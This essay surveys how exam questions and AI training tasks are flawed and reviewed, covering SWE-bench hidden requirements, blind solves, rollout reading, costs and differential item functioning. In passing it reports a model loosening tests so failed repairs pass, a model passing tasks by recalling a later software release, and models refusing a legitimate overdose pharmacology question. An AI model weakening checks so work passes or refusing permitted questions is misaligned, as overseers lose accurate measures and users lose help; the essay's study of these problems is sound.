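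GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, reduced one flaw but made another more common. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, as its developers intended, but the share whose options don't fit the stem grammatically rose from 68% to 79%. The developers filtered questions automatically, which may have favoured questions with the grammatical flaw.

Asking a model to repair flawed questions didn't solve the problem. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model TruthfulQA questions with a list of their flaws. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, and between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. The judges are noisy, so some of the new flaws may be false alarms, and newer models may do better. Even so, an author who uses a model to revise questions should recheck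 the whole question, including the parts that were fine before.

### Rules for tasks without options

Most requests to language models don't come with answer options. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) estimates that more than 90% of users' requests call for code, writing or explanation. Training tasks such as the pivot table don't have answer options either, so task writers need to know which exam rules still apply.

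| Exam rule | In an open-ended task |
|---|---|
| Clear, unambiguous wording | Applies as it stands |
| A focused question in the stem | State one clear problem and say what to hand in |
| No vague terms | Define words such as "recent" or "large", or accept any sensible reading |
| Exactly one best answer | The grader accepts every correct answer |
| No tricks | No misleading or contradictory instructions |
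| No unnecessary information | Cut padding, but keep clutter that the model is meant to sort through |
| No negative stems | Mostly lapses, since "don't edit the tests" is a reasonable instruction |
| No cues to the key | Keep the solution out of any files the model can open |
| Rules on distractors, option length and order, and "all" or "none of the above" | Nothing to apply them to |

The rules in the last row remain useful wherever there are options. *MedQA-MM* (2026), for example, uses them to audit questions about medical images.

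Open-ended tasks also need a rule that the grader must not require anything a competent reader couldn't work out. The exam lists could do without this rule because multiple-choice options show the examinee which answers the examiner will consider, so the answer key can't depend on an unstated file name. Without options, the examinee can't see what the author expects.

Hidden requirements are common in coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 code repair tasks from real open-source projects, and the model never sees the tests that grade its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless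 it happens to use that name. In another, the tests check for three bug fixes, but the description covers only one.

Some models pass such tasks anyway, which is not much better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, it referred in its reasoning to a parameter that the task description didn't require but that it remembered from a later release of the software.

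Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, applied the rule by asking two models whether, if competent developers each wrote a correct fix without seeing the tests, every fix would pass. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, its intended successor. Among tasks that people had already sorted into good and bad, the models flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones.

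Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 failed repairs then passed. Some passed only because the tests had become weaker, since 29% passed even when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. But the gap between the two rates suggests that many of the rejected repairs were correct.

### Where to draw the line

*TestJack* (2026) points out that a prompt that spelled out everything would be unreadable, and that task authors reasonably leave out what any reader would assume. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. If the prompt asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the grader may use a JSON file the model has never seen, but it may not require the program to read YAML too. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a set of tasks in several languages, allows a test only if a model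 could infer the requirement from the instructions, the data or common knowledge, and it requires the output format to be explicit.

Good engineers still disagree about what is obvious. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. It recommends writing tests early to settle which reading is right. The tests help engineers who can see them, but a model usually can't see them.

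### A spreadsheet task, rewritten

Suppose an author has a workbook with two years of orders and writes this prompt:

> Tidy up the orders workbook and give me a summary of revenue by region, flagging any weak regions.

The grader opens a sheet named "Summary". It checks that the regions are sorted from highest to lowest revenue, that the totals match a reference solution that subtracts refunds, and that the word "Weak" appears beside every region whose revenue fell by more than 10% since last year.

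A competent analyst could put the table on a sheet named "Revenue by region", list the regions alphabetically, count sales before refunds, and flag the region with the lowest total. That work would score zero. Even with the right sheet name, revenue, order and weakness each have two sensible readings, so the grader accepts only one of eight defensible tables.

Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their judges work well for task authors. The task author lists everything the grader requires and marks each requirement as stated, settled by convention, or open. For each open requirement, the author describes a reasonable answer that would fail it.

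- The sheet name is open, and guessing it takes no skill, so the prompt should state it.
- The order of the rows is open and has nothing to do with the skill, so the grader should stop checking it.
- "Revenue" is open and changes the totals, so the prompt should define it.
- "Weak" is a vague term of the kind the exam rules forbid, so the prompt should give the threshold.
- "Tidy up" has the opposite problem, because the grader never checks it. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs, requires the tests to cover everything the specification asks for. The phrase should go.

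The new prompt reads:

> The Orders sheet lists this year's and last year's orders. Add a sheet named "Summary" with one row for each region and three columns: the region, this year's revenue after refunds, and a status. Write "Weak" as the status if revenue after refunds fell by more than 10% from last year. Otherwise leave it empty. The rows can be in any order.

The task can still be difficult. The workbook might have three spellings of one region and list refunds as positive numbers in a separate column. Neither is in the prompt, but anyone who opens the workbook can see both, and noticing them is part of the skill.

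An author can also explain too much. A prompt that told the model to merge the three spellings would reveal the hard part. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes both problems in coding benchmarks, where some bug reports contain the solution and others omit names that the tests require. An author who wants to test whether the model looks for a definition of revenue can put the definition on a "Notes" sheet in the workbook, where a careful analyst would find it.

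Task authors can adapt NBME's trick of covering the options by hiding the grader and asking a colleague what they would hand in. Asking several models instead is a weaker check because, as *TestJack* notes, models can all misread a task in the same way.

### But real users write messy prompts

The first version of the spreadsheet prompt sounds much more like a real manager than the second. Models trained only on careful specifications may fail when somebody asks them to "tidy up" a workbook. Similarly, Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, says in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that models trained on perfectly formatted records break on real ones with typos and missing fields.

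Vague prompts may not hurt much. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested models on 3,651 altered versions of programming problems and found that leaving out details sometimes improved their code. But many of the problems came from HumanEval, and earlier studies found that 8% to 18% of that benchmark overlaps with training data. A model that remembers the original problem can fill in what a vague version leaves out.

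Balepur and colleagues answer the objection in their discussion of BenchMarker, arguing that if coping with noise is part of the skill, test writers should add the noise systematically. A writer who leaves in accidental flaws doesn't know which ones are there, and can't tell whether a model failed because of the noise or the subject. Some researchers already add gaps on purpose. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* mentions LHAW, which removes information from tasks step by step and measures the effect, and Ambig-SWE, which tests whether models notice missing information and ask for it.

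This reply is right but incomplete, because the main problem with the spreadsheet task is the grader, not the messy prompt. A manager who had written the prompt would probably accept an alphabetical table, and would explain what "weak" meant if the model guessed wrong. The grader does neither. An author can keep the messy prompt if the grader accepts all eight tables, or if the model can ask what the manager meant. Either takes more work than comparing one table with one reference solution.

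## What does human review catch before a question is tried out, and what does it cost?

Authors who know the rules for writing questions still leave faults in their drafts, partly because they already know what they meant to ask. Testing organisations therefore have other people review each question before any examinee answers it. Figures on what this review achieves are rare, but one American project left a detailed record. The Voluntary National Tests, later abandoned, were meant to test fourth-graders in reading and eighth-graders in mathematics. Congress asked for an outside evaluation during development. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried it out, and its *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests* (1999) follows the questions through review almost week by week.

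### Nine steps and too little time

By mid-July 1998 contractors had written 3,210 questions for a pilot test that needed 2,160, so reviewers could reject nearly a third of them. But the surplus was uneven. The writers had produced 971 reading questions on interpreting a passage when the pilot needed 572, but only 265 algebra questions when it needed 270.

The plan for checking the questions had nine steps:

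1. The two publishing companies that wrote the questions checked their own work.
2. The main contractor, the American Institutes for Research, reviewed the content with its consultants.
3. Outside subject experts reviewed it again.
4. Interviewers tried some of the questions on pupils, one pupil at a time.
5. The contractor sent the writers recommendations based on the first four steps.
6. Panels looked for bias.
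7. The writers revised the questions.
8. The board in charge of the tests reviewed them.
9. The board signed them off.

The evaluators thought this review process was more thorough than most test development, but much of the benefit was lost because of the timetable. The first four steps overlapped with the writing and one another, so nobody could build on anyone else's corrections. The writers had less than a week to revise a large number of questions before the bias panels met. In comparable programmes, such as the admission test for American medical schools, review and revision take several months.

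In June 1998 the evaluators gave 105 of the draft questions to outside experts, who flagged about half for further review. Some had no clearly correct answer, and others had two. Pupils could answer some reading questions without the passage, and other questions asked for evidence the passage didn't contain. The developers present mostly agreed and had already spotted several of the problems. The experts also noticed that few questions tested the more complex reasoning the specifications required. This is harder to fix by editing than ambiguity is, because a recall question can't easily be rewritten to test reasoning.

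The board responded by adding three months to the schedule and two more reviews. At the end of July the evaluators examined the files on 90 maths questions and 60 reading questions. They estimated that reviewers would drop about 12% of the maths questions and 20% of the reading questions, and would pass only 13% and 30% unchanged. Most of the rest needed small edits, so the reviewers were mainly repairing questions rather than rejecting them. The estimate held up fairly well. By the following April the pool had shrunk by about a fifth, to 2,546 questions.

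The files also showed how much a single round of review can miss. The experts at the June workshop made 24 specific comments. The contractor's own reviewers, reading the same questions, raised almost half of those points and also found problems that the experts had missed.

### Listening to pupils think aloud

Pupils can show how they read a question, which reviewers can only guess. Between May and July 1998, interviewers tried out 584 of the questions with 430 pupils at six sites. Each pupil first practised saying their thoughts aloud, then worked through about 14 maths questions or 10 reading questions in a two-hour session. The interviewer gave only neutral prompts until the pupil had answered, then asked directly about anything that had caused trouble. No more than nine pupils saw any one question.

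Before the sessions, staff wrote a guide to each question that predicted how a pupil might reach a right or wrong answer for good or bad reasons. For example, a question might ask how long a car will take to catch another that is 20 miles ahead and travelling 20 miles per hour slower. The question is meant to test whether pupils can turn a description into an equation, but a pupil can answer it by noticing that the gap closes in an hour. The written answer would be correct, but a pupil who was thinking aloud would reveal that they hadn't used an equation.

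The contractor concentrated on questions with written answers. The sessions covered 47 of the 55 longest maths questions but only 65 of the 953 multiple-choice ones. Of the session results the National Research Council found in the maths files, 52% included a recommendation to change the question or its rubric.

This result is weak evidence of what the think-aloud sessions added, because the questions were raw drafts and ordinary reviewers could have found many of the same problems for less money. Every pupil also saw the questions in the same order, so pupils sometimes skipped the last ones in a packet, and some interviewers wrote up their notes two weeks late. The writers were meant to use the findings in early July but had not received them by then. The evaluators still thought the case for the sessions was strong. They recommended a study of costs and benefits, which would have to use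 questions that had already been through ordinary review.

### How good were the finished questions?

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Voluntary National Tests, Year 2* (1999) describes a review of questions that were finished or nearly finished. In April 1999, 11 experts rated 120 maths questions and 90 reading questions on a five-point scale. They judged 59% of the maths questions and 46% of the reading questions fully acceptable. They found serious problems in about 10% of each set and thought the rest needed minor edits.

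Experts nearly always find something to improve, so the evaluators had mixed in some released questions from NAEP, the long-running national school assessment, without labelling them. The new questions and the NAEP questions got about the same average ratings. The experts found serious problems in 23% of the NAEP maths questions, though the sample was only about 25 questions. Review had apparently brought the new questions up to the standard of an established test, at least in the experts' judgment. Two experts rating the same question gave it the same score only 40% of the time, though they were usually within a point of each other.

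The experts' most frequent complaint was weak distractors, a fault that every list of writing rules warns against. In one example, pupils must find the value of *a* times *a*, but 2*a* is not among the options. Pupils who confuse squaring with doubling can't make their usual mistake, so the question looks easier than it is. They also marked 16 comments on maths questions as "back-door solution", the fault in the example with the two cars.

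The extra care took time. In April 1999 only 179 of the 1,080 maths questions and 133 of the 1,080 reading questions needed for the pilot were finished, and the pilot had been delayed by a year. No large group of pupils had yet answered the questions, so nobody could check whether the ones experts liked would work.

### How many drafts survive

Based on experience with other tests, the National Research Council estimated that between 30% and 75% of questions pass screening when it includes data from examinees. This range reflects losses in both review and pilot testing. The evaluators had no figures for review alone, but other programmes have since published some.

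*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) followed new questions for a Swiss exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Experts drafted 25, and the review board approved 15. The researchers also had GPT-4o draft 90 questions. They kept 45 after a first screening, most often rejecting questions because they demanded too little thought (27 cases) or had structural flaws such as cues and implausible distractors (24). The board, which didn't know which questions came from the model, approved 23 of the 45. GPT-4o was already an old model, and newer ones might do better.

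These rates don't transfer easily between programmes because standards and experience differ so much. *Development of a shared item repository for progress testing in veterinary education* reports that reviewers rejected 52% of submitted questions before any tryout. Only one of the partner schools had much recent experience writing questions for this kind of test.

Approval doesn't guarantee a sound question either. The Swiss exam also used 94 questions from an existing bank, which had passed the review board and statistical checks after earlier exams. The examiners still removed five of them afterwards for factual or formal faults.

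### Having someone else do the task

A training task can fail in more places than an exam question, because its setting and grader are software. Someone who only reads the prompt won't notice that a file is missing. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, therefore asked for a person to attempt the whole task. It used to pay outsiders a bounty for tasks, and METR's *Quality Assurance* describes the check that most submissions had to pass:

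1. The author finds a tester who is fairly skilled in the field and knows nothing about the task beyond the prompt. For a software task, the tester should have at least a few years of programming experience.
2. The tester gets the same files, software and instructions as the AI agent. If the agent can't use the internet, neither can the tester.
3. The tester works at a normal pace with a timer running, and logs progress every half hour or so and after each milestone.
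4. On programming tasks, the tester saves intermediate versions, which lets METR start an agent partway through the task later.
5. The tester answers a set of review questions at the end.

The first version of the spreadsheet task in the previous section would probably have failed this check, because the tester would have had to guess the sheet's name.

METR made two exceptions. If a task would take too long, the tester could read the instructions, explore the environment, describe an approach and finish with the help of hints. If a task came from something like a homework assignment, the author already knew that it was fair and could skip the full run. In that case, the author had to test the grader by submitting an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirm that each got the expected score. Other task authors would benefit from doing this too, because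 one good solution shows only that the grader can accept good work, not that it rejects bad work. Deliberately trying to fool the grader is an even stricter test.

METR's *Pausing the Bounty* announced that the programme had closed indefinitely to new submissions, though METR was still looking for contractors to build tasks. Under the programme, METR paid at least $300 for each hour that a professional would need, and it estimated the hours partly from the tester's log. The author and the tester split the money, so both stood to gain if the tester worked slowly, though METR kept the final say on the estimate and could do its own run of the task.

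Companies that sell training tasks use a similar check called a blind solve, in which a competent person other than the author attempts the task with only what the model will get. One founder told Barber and Denain that when a model fails every rollout, the task may be hard or it may be impossible, and a successful blind solve shows that it is possible.

One solver's success doesn't show that the task is fair. If the grader requires something the prompt doesn't mention, and half of all competent people would happen to do it anyway, a single blind solver has an even chance of missing the fault. With three solvers working separately, the chance that all of them miss it is one in eight. The solver also needs to be a person, because a tester who hands the whole task to a model learns little that the model's rollouts wouldn't show. METR encouraged testers to speed up their work with AI and asked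 them to record which tools they used. One researcher at a newer AI developer asked Barber and Denain how anyone can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs".

### What people miss when nobody reads the rollouts

A rollout resembles a think-aloud session because it records the steps between the question and the answer. Auriel, the Gemini researcher who warned against training models on perfectly formatted records, complains in *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* that teams often look only at the scores. The post is one practitioner's opinion and includes no measurements, but its examples are specific.

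In one, a model works on a code repair task for 185 messages and writes its own tests. Its solution passes those tests but fails the task's official ones. The score alone can't show whether the model misunderstood the bug or the official tests required something that the description left out. Auriel's check is to ask, "Could I solve this task with the same context the model was given?" If not, the task needs fixing before anyone trains on it.

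Other faults appear only when many rollouts run together. Auriel W describes a simulated customer database that returns records several minutes out of date when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on the old records and gets a low reward, so it learns to avoid the correct procedure. A reviewer reading the prompt would never see this fault, and a blind solver probably wouldn't either, because one person working alone doesn't make the database busy. The same is true of an environment that doesn't reset and leaves one rollout's changes in place for the next.

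Auriel W's rule of thumb is to repair the setting, rather than blame the model, once the setting causes more than 5% of rollouts to fail. Such repairs matter more when many tasks share a setting. One researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that "everyone" uses AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, and that many training settings are useless as a result.

Auriel usually needs about 90 minutes to read ten rollouts, so reading all 64 rollouts of a single task would take more than nine hours. In practice, a team has to read a sample.

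### What an exam question and a training task cost

| What the money buys | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Developing one exam question | $1,500 to $2,500 |
| Writing and reviewing one NAEP question | about $3,700 |
| Pilot testing one NAEP question | about $36,500 |
| Buying one training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |

*Automated Item Generation*, a paper on producing medical exam questions by computer, credits the first estimate to a researcher named Rudner. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* (Magzoub, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range and adds that one good question takes around 24 hours of work. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, experts think a good multiple-choice question takes 20 to 60 minutes to construct. If both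 estimates are right, writing the first draft takes less than 5% of the time.

*A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (National Academies, 2022) reports the NAEP figures and considers them unusually high. Its panel thought that most programmes spend between a few hundred dollars and $3,000 to write, review and pilot a question. NAEP rejects about half of its new questions after the pilot, which implies a cost of about $80,000 per usable question. The true figure is probably lower, because the pilot costs seem to include fixed expenses, and staff can revise a rejected question and try it again.

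Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. The setting for a task can cost extra. For example, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, or $100 per task if it supports 200 tasks.

The computing figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that a model makes 64 rollouts per task, each 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of Grok 4 at the time, that costs $480. They also assumed that a developer uses each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They concluded that developers should pay more for better tasks, since a cheap, poor task wastes expensive computing power.

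The argument is reasonable, but the cost estimate is uncertain because it relies on a projection. The rollouts Erdil and colleagues saw in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they projected 500,000 for the following year. With the shorter rollouts, the lifetime cost is $480. Their company, Mechanize, also builds training tasks, so it benefits when developers pay more for them.

### The cost of one faulty spreadsheet task

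Suppose everyone who works on the spreadsheet task earns $100 an hour. The author spends four hours on the prompt, the workbook and the grader. A colleague spends half an hour reading them, and a blind solver spends two hours solving the task. Someone then runs the model on the task ten times and reads the results. The computing costs below are based on Erdil and colleagues' longer rollouts.

| Stage | Cost of the stage | Total spent if the task is discarded here |
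|---|---|---|
| Writing | $400 | $400 |
| A colleague's review | $50 | $450 |
| Blind solve | $200 | $650 |
| Ten rollouts, with 90 minutes to read them | $225 | $875 |
| First training run | $480 | $1,355 |
| Four more training runs | $1,920 | $3,275 |

If a colleague notices that the prompt never mentions the sheet name, the author can add it in a minute, which saves nearly all the money the flaw would have wasted. Discarded tasks also raise the cost of the tasks that are kept. If half of the tasks are beyond repair at the blind solve, each remaining task has cost $1,300 by then instead of $650.

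The blind solve costs $200 and can save $2,400 in training, so it pays for itself if it catches a fault that the colleague missed in at least one task in 12. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a blind solve would need to catch a little over a third of the faults to pay for itself.

With the shorter rollouts of 2025, catching a fault saves only $480, so the blind solve must catch one in five tasks out of 12 to break even. If the solver is a lawyer at $400 an hour, the blind solve costs $800 and must catch a fault in one task out of three, even with the longer rollouts. A colleague's half-hour review is much easier to justify, and it should come first for the same reason that the think-aloud sessions should have followed ordinary review.

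These estimates include only the cost of the computing power wasted on a faulty task. That is about right for a grader that rejects every rollout, because the model learns nothing from 64 zeros. But a grader that accepts totals with the refunds left in would waste the same $2,400 and also train the model to ignore refunds, and the estimates don't include the cost of undoing that training.

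## What is fairness review for, and does it have a use in AI tasks?

Panels reviewed the Voluntary National Tests for bias as one of the nine steps in checking them. Test developers define "bias" more narrowly than most people do, and that definition determines how much of the review is useful to someone who writes tasks for a model.

### Why a gap in scores is not enough

A gap in scores between groups doesn't by itself prove that a test is biased, as the tape measure example showed. ETS calls a test fair if the conclusions people draw from its scores are equally valid for the different groups who take it. A gap is a reason to look harder at the test, but the test may be sound and the gap may come from something else, such as unequal schooling. Still, if two ways of measuring a skill are equally valid and practical, ETS wants developers to choose the one with the smaller gap.

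Suppose a question meant to test multiplication asks for the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. Pupils who don't know the metric system will get it wrong however well they multiply, so the question is less valid. But ETS would call it unfair only if some groups know the metric system less well than others. Fairness reviewers therefore look for construct-irrelevant variance that hurts some groups more than others.

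ETS sorts the causes into three kinds of barrier. The first is knowledge or skill that the test isn't about, such as the metric system in a multiplication question. A reading question that depends on the word "hoagie" has the same fault, since people in much of the United States would recognise only "sandwich".

The second kind is strong emotion. ETS would allow a maths question about the average speed of a car, even though some examinees have been in car accidents. It would reject one about the average number of children killed in car accidents each year, because some examinees, already anxious and short of time, would stop thinking about the arithmetic.

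The third kind of obstacle is physical and mostly affects people with disabilities. A pie chart that gives its data only through colour shuts out some people with poor sight. ETS also advises against Roman numerals, because screen readers can't reliably tell them from other groups of letters. NBME's original Down syndrome question, with its five sequences of numerals, would have been hard for a blind student for that reason too.

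Validity overrides all of this. A vision test is a reasonable physical barrier to a driving licence. A detailed account of an illness would be out of place in a children's reading test but may be essential in an exam for doctors.

### Two panels in July 1998

The two publishers that wrote the Voluntary National Tests each held a bias review, one in Chicago for reading and one in San Antonio for mathematics. The National Research Council sent observers to both. Each panel had about two dozen members from varied ethnic groups, and the mathematics panel included a Muslim member and a wheelchair user. The specifications also called for a mix of occupations, including business people and members of the public, but most panelists worked in education.

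The publishers trained the panellists with the test specifications, a glossary and sample problems, and told them to err on the side of caution. The panellists looked for offensive language, stereotypes and emotionally charged subjects such as death, religion and unemployment. They also checked whether the reading passages as a whole showed all kinds of people in non-stereotypical roles. Some literary passages were decades old and caused more trouble than the rest. In mathematics, the panellists objected to ethnic stereotypes and to needless brand names in shopping problems. They sometimes disagreed about whether a child should call an adult "Mr." or "Mrs." or use a first name, since religious and ethnic groups differ on this.

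The reading panel flagged about 5% of the passages, and the mathematics panel flagged 10–15% of the questions as possibly biased. An edit could fix most of them. Passages were harder to fix than questions because they came from published works whose copyright holders allowed only very small changes. The observers thought the panels were thorough and "without doctrinaire overtones".

### Dinosaurs, birthdays and owls

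Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who sat on the board in charge of the tests, was more critical of these reviews. She argued in *The Language Police* (2003) that sensitivity reviewers strip real content out of tests and textbooks. She reported that reviewers for these same tests had rejected a true story about a blind man who climbed a mountain, partly because it implied that blind people are at a disadvantage.

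Critics of fairness review can cite ETS's own guidelines, which list subjects that state clients have wanted to avoid in school tests. The list includes dinosaurs, fossils, birthdays, Halloween, school dances, labour unions, theme parks and global warming. Mentioning owls may also require checking with the client, because they are a sensitive subject in some Native American nations.

ETS allows test writers to use any subject that is important for validity if no equally good substitute exists. A biology test can cover evolution, and an American history test can describe deaths in Vietnam. ETS also warns that an "overly fervent application" of its fairness guidelines can damage validity.

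This defence works well for tests of biology or history but is weak for reading tests. No single subject is necessary to measure reading, so a reviewer can always justify dropping one more, and the remaining passages may be dull. ETS itself says that a very important purpose of reading is to learn new things. This drawback is hard to weigh because organisations count the passages that reviewers flag but not the ones that writers never submit.

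### Differential item functioning, step by step

Panels can only predict which questions will put a group at a disadvantage. Once enough people have answered a question, psychometricians can check it for differential item functioning (DIF), where people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from impact, the overall difference in performance between two groups. The usual test for DIF is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which biostatisticians devised in 1959. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to exam questions.

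Take the question from ETS about a parking garage that stamps tickets, and suppose that 150 city children and 150 rural children have answered it as part of a longer test. (The numbers are invented.) The method has four steps:

1. Sort all the children into bands by their total score on the test.
2. In each band, count the right and wrong answers in the reference group (here the city children) and the focal group, which is the one the developer is worried about.
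3. Compare the two groups' odds of success in each band. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.
4. Combine the bands into a single ratio, giving bands with more children more weight.

For the last step, let A and B be the right and wrong answers in the reference group, C and D the right and wrong answers in the focal group, and T the total number of children in the band. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is:

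α = (sum over bands of A × D ÷ T) ÷ (sum over bands of B × C ÷ T)

| Score band | City, right (A) | City, wrong (B) | Rural, right (C) | Rural, wrong (D) | A × D ÷ T | B × C ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| High | 72 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| All | 110 | 40 | 55 | 95 | 17.4 | 7.6 |

In the low band, the city children's odds are 8 to 12 and the rural children's are 20 to 60, so the city children's odds are twice as high. They are 2.25 times as high in the middle band and 3 times as high in the top band. The combined ratio is 17.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 2.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

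Now suppose that rural children had done just as well on this question as city children in the same band. The ratio would be 1, but only 53% of the rural children would have answered correctly, against 73% of the city children, because more of the rural children are in the low band. The gap would be 20 points without any DIF. In the table the gap is 37 points, and DIF accounts for the other 17.

Psychometricians then convert the ratio to the scale that ETS uses for difficulty:

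MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result means the question is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. The garage question scores −1.95. For scale, *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) calculates that at a value of −1, if half of the reference group at some ability level answers a question correctly, about 39% of the focal group at the same level will do so.

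Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, an introduction for readers without specialised knowledge of measurement, sets out the categories and what test assemblers do with them:

| Category | Size of MH D-DIF, ignoring the sign | What ETS does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1, or not significantly different from zero | Uses these questions first |
| B | Everything between A and C | Uses them if category A runs short, smallest values first |
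| C | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 | Uses them only if the test plan requires it, with a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement |

The garage question is a B, although it looks like a clear C. With only 300 children, the standard error of the −1.95 is about 0.7, so the true value could easily be smaller than 1 in magnitude. The same percentages from 3,000 children would make it a C.

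### What DIF can't show

A large DIF value doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer on a nursing exam, which women may find easier than men with the same total score. The question is fair if every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be fair on a test of general knowledge. DIF can also appear when the total score is a poor measure of the skill a question tests. If a maths test is mostly algebra, people with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so the few geometry questions may show DIF even if nothing is wrong with them.

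The method is also partly circular, since it uses total scores on the test to judge the test's own questions. ETS reduces the problem by running the analysis once, dropping the questions with high DIF values from the total, and matching people again on what is left. That works if only a few questions are faulty. If every question were set in a parking garage, the rural children's totals would fall along with their answers, and no single question would stand out. Panels can catch this sort of bias, which DIF misses.

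### Reviewers and statistics seldom agree

Review panels and DIF seem to detect different things. At ACT, which runs a large American admissions test, a diverse panel examines questions flagged for high DIF. Lin and Steedle report in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that "practically none" of these reviews find a reason for bias. Some of the flagged maths questions contain only numbers and symbols.

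Many of the flags are probably due to chance. Lin and Steedle looked at 10,204 questions that ACT tried out between September 2019 and February 2020. When they compared male with female examinees, or white with minority examinees, about 6% of the questions fell in category B or C. They then simulated English tests with no DIF, and the method still put up to 4% of the questions in those categories. If real tryouts behave like the simulation, chance could explain up to two-thirds of the flags.

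Chance can't explain all of them, though. Among the maths questions with moderate DIF between the sexes, 116 favoured male examinees and 54 favoured female examinees, whereas chance would have split them about evenly. Harder questions also tended to favour male examinees in all four subjects. A reviewer reading one question at a time couldn't find that pattern.

Reviewers do seem to be good at spotting visible flaws. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, 39 trained reviewers checked 75 questions whose flaws the researchers had classified in advance. They identified cultural flaws, such as a question that unfairly favours one sex, more accurately than technical flaws, such as factual errors.

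The ACT result is also weaker evidence against panels than it might seem. Every question had already been through a bias review before the tryout, so the reviewers of the flagged questions were looking at what the first review had missed. A proper comparison would give pupils the questions that panels had rejected, which testing organisations have good reasons not to do.

### Which barriers matter to a model

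Screening for emotional barriers largely loses its purpose in AI tasks. A model won't lose exam time to a sad passage, and avoiding painful subjects could do harm. People ask chatbots about illness, divorce, eviction and losing a job, all of which are on the list of subjects that some states keep out of school tests. A model whose training tasks left them out would be least prepared for the questions that most need a careful answer. A developer could reasonably use the list as a reminder of what a set of tasks should cover.

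Upsetting material is still a concern in AI tasks in two ways. Contractors who write, review and blind-solve the tasks should know in advance if the material is disturbing. Also, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may refuse a legitimate pharmacology question about an overdose. Its zero would then reflect its caution rather than its knowledge of pharmacology, much as an upset pupil's wrong answer is poor evidence of their arithmetic.

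Physical barriers also mostly disappear, although a model that reads only text can't use a scanned table any more than a blind examinee can. In both cases, the remedy is to supply the table as text, unless reading images is part of the skill being tested.

It is still worth checking whether a task requires irrelevant knowledge, but the likely problems are different for AI. ETS warns writers about words such as "joist", "aria" and "sloop", which many adults don't know. A current language model has no trouble with these words and is much more likely to misread a convention that differs between countries. Suppose the orders workbook from the spreadsheet task contains a refund entered as the text "1.250", which means 1,250 in Germany and 1.25 in the United States. The model can apply either convention, but it has no way to determine which one the author meant. An American reviewer might never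 notice the problem, while a German one would see it at once. This is the best practical argument for following ETS's advice to recruit writers and reviewers from varied backgrounds, even when no human will take the test.

### DIF between models and between languages

Psychometricians can also run a DIF analysis with models as the examinees. They match the models on total score, then check whether two families of models, such as those from two developers, have different odds of answering a particular question correctly. High DIF might mean that the question was in one family's training data, or that the grader expects a format that one family uses more often.

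The main difficulty is having too few examinees. ACT wants at least 200 people in each group, but Balepur and colleagues tested only ten models. Kromrey and Parshall's *Screening Items for Bias* reports simulations in which the Mantel-Haenszel method was still usable with 50 examinees, only 10 of them in the focal group. Ten models are too few even by that standard. Running each model 100 times doesn't help, because the extra rollouts show how that one model behaves, not how its family does.

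Researchers have found ways to test for DIF cautiously in small pools. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, sorts the models into only three bands of ability. It simulates 5,000 sets of results in which no question has any DIF, and flags a question only if its DIF value exceeds a cut-off based on those simulations. The strictest cut-off is set so that only 5% of the simulated sets contain any question above it. This guards against the false alarms that seem to be common at ACT.

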